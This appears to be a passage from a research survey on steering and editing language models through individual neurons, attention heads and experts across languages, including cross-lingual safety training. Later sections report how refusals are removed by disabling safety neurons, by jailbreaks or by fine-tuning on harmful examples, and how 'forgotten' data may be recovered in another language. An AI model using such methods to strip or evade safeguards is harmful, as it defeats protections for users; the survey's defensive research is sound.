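*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) builds a theory of single-neuron steering on this curve. A behaviour changes when the cosine passes a trigger, and the output collapses into repetition or nonsense when it passes a ceiling. A neuron can control the behaviour only if the trigger is below the ceiling, and Liu calls the range between them the control window. Liu acknowledges that, put this way, the theory is close to a definition. Its value depends on predicting the two limits before changing the neuron.

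The evidence on language comes from neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. Adding its write direction to the residual stream switched the model's output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. The switch works when the resulting stream has a cosine between 0.32 and 0.84 with the write direction, which requires adding a vector about 34% to 155% as long as the stream. None of ten random neurons in the same layer had this effect, but a sample of ten can't rule out that up to 28% of neurons would.

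After Liu stopped the addition, the model mostly kept writing in Chinese. The text it had already written seems to be the reason, because when the model was given a Chinese opening without any steering, it continued in Chinese on 11 of the 12 prompts. Briefly steering the model at the start of an answer may therefore be enough to set the answer's language.

In Llama-3.1-8B, neuron 13,312 in layer 19 switches addition to multiplication. Given a prompt such as "7 + 5 =", the model answers 12 until the cosine reaches about 0.3 and then answers 35. The output starts to break down at about 0.75. A neuron in Qwen3.5-2B makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible".

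These experiments don't show that changing one unit can steer a model in every language. Changing the Qwen3 neuron steers the model only toward Chinese, which is probably one of that model's strongest languages. The arithmetic neuron was tested on sums written in symbols, which aren't specific to any language. Word problems in Thai and Swahili would be a better test.

The experiments show a weakness in the gradient-based scores used in many studies of shared and language-specific units. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and these neurons have almost no effect until the change is large enough to cross a threshold. Liu's language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient, and the arithmetic neuron came last in a pool of 61. Liu found these neurons by comparing activations on contrasting prompts and then testing the candidates.

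### Can anyone predict the window?

The ceiling is the more predictable limit. When Liu steered with random neurons, the output of seven models collapsed once the addition was on average 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream. Gemma-3-4B's output collapsed at 0.31 times, possibly because nearly all of its stream's length comes from one channel. Suppose one channel has the value 1,000 and 2,303 others have a size of 1. The whole stream has a length of about 1,001, but the ordinary channels together have a length of only 48. An addition 0.31 times as long as the stream is then more than six times as long as the ordinary channels combined. However, Phi-3.5-mini also has a concentrated stream and tolerated an addition 1.38 times as long as the stream, and the correlation between concentration and fragility over all eight models was not statistically significant.

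Gemma 3 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream. As a result, the cosine stayed below 0.2 no matter how far Liu raised a single neuron's value, so the neuron could not reach even a trigger of 0.3 by itself.

Liu then made predictions for 15 neurons not used to develop the theory, all of which concerned safety behaviour rather than language or arithmetic. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average. Liu also predicted whether each neuron had a usable window and was right in 11 cases, but always guessing "yes" would have been right in 10. The main difficulty is the trigger, which Liu could estimate only from the type of behaviour and the neuron's depth in the model. An attempt to predict it from the effects of small additions failed.

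*Leverage Is Not Reach*, by a single author at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is good evidence that a few neurons can switch a behaviour cleanly. It doesn't show how common such neurons are, because it studies a hand-picked set.

There is independent support for the general idea of a window. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model in which the steering vector is a difference of averages between texts with some property and texts without it. In their model, adding α times this vector multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. M is the average log-probability of the token after texts with the property, minus the average after texts without it. Here is an invented example of steering towards French:

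| Strength α | English word (M = 0) | Suitable French word (M = 2) | French word for "the" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

As the steering strength increases, the suitable French word becomes more likely at first, then less likely as the probability shifts to the token most typical of French, which the model would eventually repeat endlessly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models. They also found that the best strength depends on the prompt, so a strength tuned on English prompts could easily be too weak or too strong in Swahili.

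### Setting the output language in practice

Users usually tell a model which language they want, so steering is useful only if it improves on that instruction. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested this with four models trained to follow instructions. For each of six languages, they ranked neurons by how well each neuron's average value separated text in that language from text in others. They then fixed the top and bottom 1,000 neurons, each at its median value for the target language, while the model answered questions or summarised news.

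They report that this reduced output in the wrong language by only 0.83% on average and improved task performance by 0.1%. A plain average over the 48 results in their main table gives a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, but most of that comes from one model's two results in Japanese. Without them, the average reduction is 0.8 points. The share of answers in the wrong language rose in 13 of the 48 cases.

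| Model | Task | Wrong language before | Wrong language after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7B | Japanese questions | 72% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chinese questions | 14% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Japanese summaries | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-13B | Chinese summaries | 18% | 31% |
| BLOOMZ-7B | Indonesian summaries | 13% | 34% |

The effect was weak partly because changing the neurons usually made words in the target language more likely, but not the most likely. If a Japanese word rises from 5% to 30% while an English word stays at 50%, a model that always picks the most likely word still writes English. The change may have been too small to reach what Liu calls the trigger.

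Xie and colleagues also conclude that the neurons affect both content and language. In Llama-3-8B's answers to Japanese questions, the language changed in 16% of cases, while a score for similarity in meaning to the reference answer changed noticeably in 37%. At least a fifth of the answers therefore changed in content without changing language. About half of the content changes were improvements, so the neurons' effect on content is not simply harmful.

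The method used to change the neurons may be part of the problem. Xie and colleagues replaced activations with fixed values, but Gurgurov and colleagues found that adding to activations or multiplying them worked better than replacing them. Gurgurov and colleagues' method was more effective for languages with plenty of training data, where models need the least help.

Amplification can also reduce accuracy. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) selected neurons with Tang and colleagues' entropy score and steered output towards nearly all the languages tested. Amplifying a language's own neurons changed accuracy in that language by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and the test. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 7.2 points on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Misidentifying a user's language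 could therefore reduce accuracy more than identifying it correctly would improve it.

A language detector alone is also a poor measure of success, because it may accept gibberish in Thai as Thai. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of steering in 32 languages, therefore combines the share of answers in the right language, L, with their relevance to the question, R:

score = 2 · L · R / (L + R)

If 90% of the answers are in the right language but their relevance is 10%, the score is 18%, below the simple average of 50%.

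### Features trained on many languages

Steering with features could separate language from content more cleanly, but most sparse autoencoders are trained mainly on English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained two sets of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one on English Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. The steering vector for a language was the difference between the features' average values in that language and in the others. One test gave the model a prompt in one language, such as German, to translate an English sentence into that language, while steering the model towards another, such as Spanish.

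In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual autoencoders gave better language control, translations and summaries than the English-only ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gains in quality were smaller and language control was about the same. A public set of autoencoders for the Llama model hardly worked for steering at any layer, and its features barely distinguished the languages. All the measurements were automatic, and neither model had been trained to follow instructions.

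The second part of the study is a rule for choosing the layer. It computes the correlations between the language vectors in each layer and finds f, the share of the variation that lies along the most important direction:

f = largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / sum of all its eigenvalues

The study treats f as a measure of what languages share and 1 − f as a measure of what separates them, and picks layers where both are about 0.5. In the residual stream, this rule selected layer 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma. Steering towards a language other than the prompt's worked best at or near these layers, so the rule could save developers from testing every layer.

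The study's explanation for why the rule works is less convincing. Each vector is one language minus the others, so the vectors can't all point the same way. With only two languages, they would be exact opposites, but f would still be 1, which is supposed to indicate the most shared structure. A high f may instead mean that a single contrast, such as European languages against Asian ones, accounts for most of the differences.

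Steering is most useful when a plain instruction fails. In *LangFIR* (2026), models read an English passage and question and had to answer in one of five other languages. A written instruction almost always led to English answers, and every steering method did better on average. A vector based on a few selected features scored 19.4, and one made by subtracting average activations scored 18.9, so selecting features added little on this task. For translating single sentences, the instruction worked better than steering.

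Language vectors can also improve reasoning. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) gave a model worked examples in English and shifted its activations towards the language of the question. Accuracy on the MGSM mathematics problems rose by 4.9 points on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked about as well as having the model translate the examples first.

### Control without necessity

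Researchers have used the term "super-neuron" for neurons that steer a model strongly when amplified but matter little when masked. A super-neuron is nearly the opposite of a super weight, which a model needs in order to function but which doesn't select any particular behaviour. A super weight may lack this control because, in Liu's measurements, it accounts for 95% to 99% of the stream's length on the first token but only 3% to 12% on the tokens that the model is writing.

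The saturation curve shows how a neuron can steer the model without being necessary to it. Suppose a neuron normally contributes 2% of the stream's length, at right angles to the rest. Masking it turns the stream by about one degree, which later layers can probably tolerate. Amplifying it until its contribution is half as long as the rest of the stream turns the stream by about 26 degrees, well past a trigger at a cosine of 0.3. Masking tests only whether the model needs the neuron's ordinary small contribution, so it doesn't show how later layers would respond to a large one.

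Masking may also understate how necessary a neuron is. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) reports that switching these neurons off completely gave misleading results, while weakening them steadily reduced the model's ability to identify emotion and rhetoric. The paper's explanation is that other parts of the model compensate when a neuron is fully off. If so, a neuron may seem dispensable only because it has a backup, as with the four critical neurons in the small Llama 3.2 models.

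A neuron can also control a model's output while its value stays within its normal range. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied questions in which a model must go from a city, such as Dallas, to its state and then to the state's capital. In most examples, multiplying one neuron's value by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). This neuron does ordinary work in the model, so it may have some necessity as well as control. As with Liu's arithmetic neuron, it would be useful to know whether it does the same work when the question is in Thai.

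### One neuron or a set of heads

Changing a single unit sometimes has most of the effect of a full steering vector and sometimes has very little. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) steered models to decline ambiguous questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing three neurons made the model decline 52.0% of the questions in one set, compared with 58.2% for 100 neurons. In Gemma-7B, changing one neuron made the model decline 11.6% of the questions in another set, compared with 56.8% for the full vector.

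Attention heads may be better suited to steering properties of a whole answer, such as style. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) rank heads using pairs of prompts, such as "talk in prose" and "talk in verse". They run the model on the prose prompt, replace one head's output with its output on the verse prompt, and measure how much more likely a verse answer becomes relative to a prose one. They then steer with the top-ranked heads, either by adding the average difference in the heads' outputs between the two kinds of prompt or by inserting their average output on the verse prompts.

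They compared this ranking with three others: one based on the effect of setting each head to zero, one based on probes, and one random. The table shows how often steering succeeded in Qwen-14B, averaged over many strengths and numbers of heads.

| Heads ranked by | Less flattery, difference added | Less flattery, average inserted | Verse, difference added | Verse, average inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
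| Effect of swapping in the other output | 78% | 77% | 28% | 20% |
| Effect of setting the head to zero | 79% | 24% | 36% | 8% |
| Probe accuracy | 66% | 77% | 17% | 45% |
| Random | 64% | 59% | 17% | 10% |

Heads chosen by the swapping method usually beat random heads, but random heads also did well at reducing flattery, so much of that effect doesn't depend on finding the right heads. Averaging results across settings also hides some of the differences, because the settings include steering all the heads at once, which makes their ranking irrelevant. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues inserted averages, heads chosen by the effect of setting them to zero did worse than random ones, so the heads that a model needs for a behaviour are not always good places to control it.

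As with a single neuron, success rose with steering strength and the number of attention heads, levelled off, and then fell. Using more units does not remove the upper limit.

It is hard to say whether heads or neurons are better for steering in many languages, because these studies tested different behaviours and did not compare languages. Lasnier and colleagues' language heads are promising because they are the same for every target language. However, their output differs between languages, so steering through them would still need a separate vector for each one.

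### Safety steering that starts from English

Safety steering would be most valuable where models rarely refuse harmful requests, as in many low-resource languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering with a refusal direction taken from English activations restored safe behaviour in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, without any training data in those languages. The paper tested this on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

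This can be true even though Oppong and colleagues found that little of the English harm signal remains in Hausa. A monitor depends on the request itself to move the stream along the English direction. Steering adds that movement directly, so it only needs later layers to respond in the same way in both languages.

The same fact creates a problem for harmless requests. A constant push moves all requests towards refusal, so it can't make the model better at telling harmful and harmless ones apart. Suppose that refusal works like the monitor's threshold in the earlier example, with the same normally distributed scores. If the model is to refuse 90% of harmful requests, the share of harmless ones it also refuses depends on the distance between the two averages:

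| Distance between the averages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| 3.61 | 1% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 1 | 61% |

The distance is probably smallest in the languages that a model handles worst, where steering seems most needed. A developer could limit steering to requests that a monitor flags, but monitors also work worst in those languages.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* reports that MMLU scores fell by less than 0.35 points. This is weak evidence that steering has few side effects, because a model can do well on English exam questions and still refuse a harmless question in Igala. The study also found that, in the same model, directions from a sparse autoencoder did less damage to responses to harmless requests than directions computed by subtracting average activations.

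English is also not always the best source for a direction. Ivanova found that directions from languages in which a model reliably refuses transfer to many other languages, while those from languages in which it rarely refuses don't work well anywhere. This supports starting from English or from several languages with reliable refusals. For sentiment, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared directions from English word lists with those from multilingual lists. Both changed the tone of the output in the 11 languages tested, but the multilingual lists were especially important for languages with less training data.

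Training might avoid the problem of a constant push, because it can teach a model to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained only the parts of a model that several languages share for safety, and the model refused harmless requests about as rarely as before.

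## Do edits and safety training carry across languages through shared units?

Steering lasts only while someone applies it, whereas an edit or further training changes a model's weights permanently. If all languages rely on the same weights, a developer could correct a factual error or strengthen a refusal in English and have the change apply in every language. So far, though, researchers have found it easier to damage a model's behavior in several languages through shared units than to repair it.

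### Neurons for a type of fact

A fact such as "the CEO of NVIDIA is Jensen Huang" has a subject (NVIDIA), a relation (CEO) and an object (Jensen Huang). In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 2 that respond to the relation, regardless of which company or person the question is about. They counted every output of the three MLP matrices as a neuron, which gives 835,584 in the 7-billion-weight model. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the neurons by how well their average values separated English questions about that relation from other questions, and set the top 3,000 to zero.

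They then asked 50 new questions per relation, about different subjects. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Some relations depended on far more neurons than others. Zeroing just 50 neurons lowered accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, but the model still answered about 20% of questions about people's occupations correctly with 50,000 neurons zeroed.

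Liu and colleagues translated the questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and zeroed the same 3,000 neurons, which they had found using only English. Accuracy fell in nearly all of these languages. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same machinery to recall facts in different languages, although it was already poor at many of the Chinese and Japanese questions. The neurons are also unlikely to be constants, because a constant could not distinguish one relation from another.

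Removing these neurons can impair other facts too. The sets for "mother" and "father" share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and removing the neurons for "father" also lowered accuracy on questions about mothers.

### Writing a new fact

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested them in four other languages. The editing methods treat a down-projection as a memory. The list of neuron values that a subject produces is the key, and the vector that the matrix writes to the residual stream in response is the value. The simplest method, ROME, changes the matrix so that the English key k₁ produces an additional vector r₁, which makes the new answer likely. If the same subject has the key k₂ in another language, the edited matrix adds

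α · r₁, where α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

and C summarises the keys of ordinary text. For the English key itself, α is 1. In layer 20 it averaged 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu, so a question in Hindi received about a fortieth of the edit.

The table shows how often the new answer became more probable than the old one on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. AlphaEdit is a later method that edits many facts at once and is designed to avoid directions that ordinary text uses.

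| Method (edits in English) | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |

These figures probably overstate the transfer. The table has no row for the unedited model, which may already rank some of the new answers above the old ones, especially in languages where it has barely learned the old ones. That could also explain why ROME's English edits seem to work better in German than in English.

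A second calculation supports this suspicion. Let r₂ be the vector that an edit made directly in the other language would write. Verma and colleagues split the gap between r₂ and what the English edit delivers into two parts:

(gap / length of r₁)² = (γ − α)² + (length of r₂⊥ / length of r₁)²

Here γ measures how far r₂ extends along r₁, and r₂⊥ is the part of r₂ at right angles to r₁, so no multiple of r₁ can produce it. For Hindi, the average values give (0.231 − 0.025)² + 0.901², about 0.85. Without an edit, α would be 0 and the sum would be 0.87. The English edit therefore closed only about 1% of the squared gap in Hindi, and about 15% in German. It is hard to attribute a 50% success rate in Hindi to such a small edit.

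Training a model to use more similar keys across languages might help. Verma and colleagues did this with parallel facts, and α rose steeply, but the results were mixed. The gap in the table is approximate because it is calculated from their averages.

| Language | α before and after | Squared gap before and after | ROME's success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.88 | 72.6%, 61.2% |
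| Hindi | 0.03, 0.62 | 0.85, 1.03 | 49.6%, 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.97 | 46.7%, 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09, 0.58 | 0.98, 1.00 | 33.6%, 39.5% |

The gap shrank slightly in German, where success fell, and grew in Urdu, where success rose most. So the gap is a poor predictor of whether an individual change will help, which fits the weak correlations (0.10 to 0.22) that Verma and colleagues report between the gap and the loss in transfer. The extra training also lowered accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points.

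Choosing a different layer doesn't solve the problem. Verma and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the layer where a fact seems to be located isn't necessarily the best one to edit, so they picked the most favourable of seven layers for each of 82 facts. The best layer varied widely from fact to fact, but even at that layer, r₂⊥ was 0.77 to 0.80 times as long as r₁.

### Chinese and English edits

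In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) tested edits in both directions between Chinese and English. They assembled 1,010 false facts on subjects such as Chinese literature and history. They started from Chinese because test sets translated from English tend to omit such subjects. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the edited facts after 1,000 edits with each of two methods.

| Method | Language of the edits | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
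|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| MEMIT | Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| PMET | English | 43.2% | 19.6% |
| PMET | Both | 43.2% | 19.9% |

MEMIT's edits in one language probably had almost no effect in the other. After English edits, the model scored nearly 50% in Chinese, but the unedited model would probably score about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English. This estimate comes from PMET, which got almost the same scores whichever language it edited and so probably changed very little. An unedited model can score above zero because the measure compares answers token by token, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. Editing in both languages worked in both, which suggests a practical but laborious remedy.

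Hu and colleagues found that the changes from Chinese and English edits were nearly at right angles and concluded that the model stores knowledge of the two languages separately, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles anyway. Editing also involves finding a vector that makes a particular word likely, and the Chinese and English words differ, so the vectors could differ even if the model stored the fact only once. Verma and colleagues are more cautious and note that the layer a method changes need not be where the model stores the fact.

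This would also explain why edits can fail to carry across languages that share relation-specific neurons. The model may use the same neurons in several languages to recognize that a question asks for a CEO, but need different vectors to produce the name in each. Zeroing the shared neurons would then harm answers in all of these languages, while a new vector written in English would mainly improve answers in English.

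### Forgetting in one language

Developers use unlearning to make a model forget private data or dangerous knowledge, usually through further training. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that the model forgets mostly in the language used for that training, though the effect partly transfers between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken considerably across scripts, and may transfer better in one direction than the other. A person might therefore recover "forgotten" information by asking for it in another language.

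*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that this asymmetry could arise when languages' representations only partly overlap, because training would remove the information in one language and leave traces in another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) links transfer to shared scripts, language families and the amount of each language in the model's training data.

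Tests of forgetting need a baseline as much as tests of editing do. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, a Gemma 2 model learned a set of facts in English. Before any unlearning, it scored 97 on them in English, 86 in German, 47 in Russian and 12 in Chinese. A low Chinese score after unlearning would be weak evidence of forgetting, because the model could hardly recall the facts in Chinese before.

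### Training a skill

Training super weights alone made models worse in English. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training language-specific neurons instead would help a skill learned in English carry over to other languages. They selected neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo using methods including Tang and colleagues' entropy score, then trained them on English examples from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In Llama 3.1, they also trained the attention layers on these examples.

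Adding the neurons made almost no difference. Accuracy without and with them was 80.5% and 80.1–80.2% in Vietnamese, 75.0% and 74.9% in Hindi, and 70.0% and 69.8–70.0% in Urdu. Training random neurons gave similar results.

Part of the reason may be that Urdu-specific neurons are mostly inactive on English text. A neuron with a value near zero receives almost no training signal, so English examples would barely change it. The experiment shows that these neurons are poor at transferring a skill from English to Urdu, but they might still be useful when Urdu training examples are available.

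Mondal and colleagues also tried overriding the neurons' values while the model ran, but this gave no consistent gain. Fixing one set of neurons at their average values for Chinese text cut Llama 3.1's exact-match score on a Chinese reading test from 56 to 10. Doing the same with neurons chosen by another method raised the score from 56 to 61.

Experts that several languages use for the same task have been more promising. In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave mixture-of-experts models the same problems in English and another language, then picked out the problems that a model solved only in English. In each middle layer, they identified up to eight routed experts (not the always-active shared ones) that the router favored when the model solved the task in English.

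They then trained the model on answers in the other language, with a penalty for routing these problems differently from English:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ p_English · ln(p_English / p_other)

The sum has one entry for each selected expert and one for all the others combined, p is the share of the router's weight that each entry receives, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the selected experts get 60% of the weight in English but 30% in Bengali, split among them in the same proportions, the sum is 0.19. It is zero when the shares are the same in both languages.

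The table shows average accuracy over mathematics, logic and general knowledge in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish. "Routing boost" is Bandarkar and colleagues' method, which needs no training.

| Model | No training | Routing boost | Ordinary fine-tuning | Routing-aligned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.9% | 27.1% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.3% | 42.4% | 52.1% | 54.6% |

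Aligning the routing improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 2.0 and 2.5 points, though in Qwen1.5-MoE ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the total improvement. The method also needs training examples in every target language, so a developer can't train only in English and rely on the shared experts to transfer the training to other languages. However, Deng and colleagues found that experts identified for a task in one language could serve the same purpose in others.

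### Safety training through attention heads

The most direct test of a safety repair across languages comes from Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*. They first found the attention heads that matter most in each language, using five simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They then trained a copy of the model to give harmful answers and moved the original's weights the opposite way:

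new weights = old weights − λ · (weights of the harmful copy − old weights)

They changed only the output projections of the selected heads. This affects about 3% of the model's weights but half of all its heads, so the edit is much broader than a repair to a few units.

One version of Soteria uses a single set of heads for every language, drawn from those that rank highly in at least 75% of the twelve languages tested. The table shows how often four models gave unsafe answers on the MultiJail benchmark before and after this edit. Each figure is an unweighted average over the languages in its group, calculated from Banerjee and colleagues' results.

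| Model | English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German | Hindi, Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian | Bengali, Tamil, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42%, then 19% | 44%, then 25% | 39%, then 23% |
| Qwen2 7B | 23%, then 11% | 22%, then 12% | 30%, then 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 30%, then 16% | 29%, then 23% | 12%, then 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20%, then 4% | 24%, then 18% | 22%, then 19% |

The repair reduced unsafe answers in every group, but not equally. In Phi-3.5-mini, it removed nearly four fifths of them in the first group and only about a tenth in the last. Mistral's low rates of unsafe answers in the last group may partly reflect poor command of those languages, since a model needs to write coherent Telugu to give much harmful help in it.

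Phi-3.5-mini got worse in Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian, Bengali and Telugu on XThreatBench, the second benchmark Banerjee and colleagues used, although they describe the improvement as consistent. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 5% to 16% in Thai but fell from 7% to 2% in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have seen an improvement.

It is also uncertain how much the choice of heads matters. For Llama 3.1, the version of Soteria with separate heads for each language cut unsafe answers to about 15% to 20% in the most widely used languages. Reversing the largest 3% of the harmful changes, wherever they were in the model, left the rate at 30% to 35%. This suggests that location matters, but comparing the chosen heads with random ones would test this more directly.

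### Safety training through shared experts

Shared experts process every token in every language, so they seem an ideal place for a safety repair. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trained only the shared experts of four mixture-of-experts models, using pairs of safe and unsafe answers. It adjusted a number of weights equal to at most 0.25% of each model's total. The share of harmful requests that the models answered fell from 61.3% to 8.5% in DeepSeekMoE, from 27.5% to 15.6% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 20.7% to 2.4% in GLM-4.7-Flash, and from 5.8% to 1.1% in Qwen3.5.

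In Qwen1.5-MoE, the researchers compared this with training the routed experts that responded most to harmful requests. They used a variant also meant to preserve the model's existing safety neurons. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The last column shows results after the researchers disabled safety-related neurons in both kinds of expert.

| Experts trained | Harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered | Harmful requests answered after damage |
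|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% | 26.3% |
| Three routed (about as many trained weights as for shared) | 22.2% | 66.0% | 25.9% |
| Ten routed (four to five times as many) | 18.8% | 63.7% | 27.0% |
| Shared | 13.1% | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Shared and three routed | 8.2% | 61.8% | 4.8% |

Training the shared experts clearly worked better than training many more weights in routed experts. Meng and colleagues go further and call it necessary, but training ten routed experts also reduced harmful answers by about a third. Part of the difference may be that a shared expert learns from every token, while a routed expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it.

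Their main results compare models and attacks, not languages. A shared expert is active in both Swahili and English, but it may respond differently to harmful requests in the two languages. Repeating the Qwen1.5-MoE comparison with translated requests would show whether the advantage of shared experts holds outside English.

### Damage takes the same route

A unit that could spread a repair to every language could also spread a mistake or deliberate tampering. In an accidental case from Hu and colleagues' results, Llama-3-8B gave the expected answers to only 2.2% of *unrelated* questions in Chinese and 4.0% in English after 1,000 Chinese edits with AlphaEdit. The damage reached English even though the edits had worked only 1.9% of the time in Chinese.

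Damage does not always spread like this. Editing Mistral-7B in Chinese with MEMIT reduced the same measure to 12.2% in Chinese but left it at 85.6% in English. An edit can therefore ruin a model's performance in one language while test results in another look nearly normal.

Safety behaviour is most at risk when it is concentrated in a few places. Meng and colleagues report that refusal in some open models depends on a small fraction of their neurons. Losing those neurons is harder to notice than losing a super weight, because a model that no longer refuses harmful requests can still write fluently and do well on ordinary tests.

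Strengthening a model's shared experts may even make it more vulnerable to damage in its routed experts. When Meng and colleagues damaged safety-related neurons in Qwen3.5's routed experts, the version with trained shared experts answered 13.2% of harmful requests, compared with 5.9% for the original. They suspect that this model's shared experts are too small to compensate and that training them disturbed the routing.

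### Protecting shared units

Spreading a safety function over more units can make it harder to remove. In Qwen1.5-MoE, training three routed experts as well as the shared ones cut harmful answers after damage from 16.6% to 4.8%. But the same combination did worse against jailbreaks in the undamaged model, at 61.8% compared with 56.5%. Safety training also gave limited protection against an attacker who can retrain the model. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, models whose shared experts had received the safety training still answered 47% to 87% of the harmful requests, compared with 53% to 94% for the originals.

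Besides running a checksum on the weight file, developers could have a running system compare its few super weights with a spare copy, which would take almost no compute. Neither check protects an open model that an attacker has downloaded, because the attacker can skip the check. Developers also can't use a checksum to find out whether an authorised edit worked as intended.

Verma and colleagues recommend testing every edit, particularly safety-related ones, in each language in which people use the model. The tests should compare answers before and after the edit, since the model may already have given the desired answer. They should also include unrelated questions, to catch damage, and rephrased ones. After MEMIT's English edits to Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 75.5% on the original English wording but 39.1% on a paraphrase.

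Checking that an edit works in a language takes more than a handful of questions. If the edit fails on 5% of requests in that language, there is a 36% chance that 20 random tests will all pass (0.95²⁰). It takes 59 tests to bring that chance below 5%, and 299 if the edit fails on only 1% of requests.
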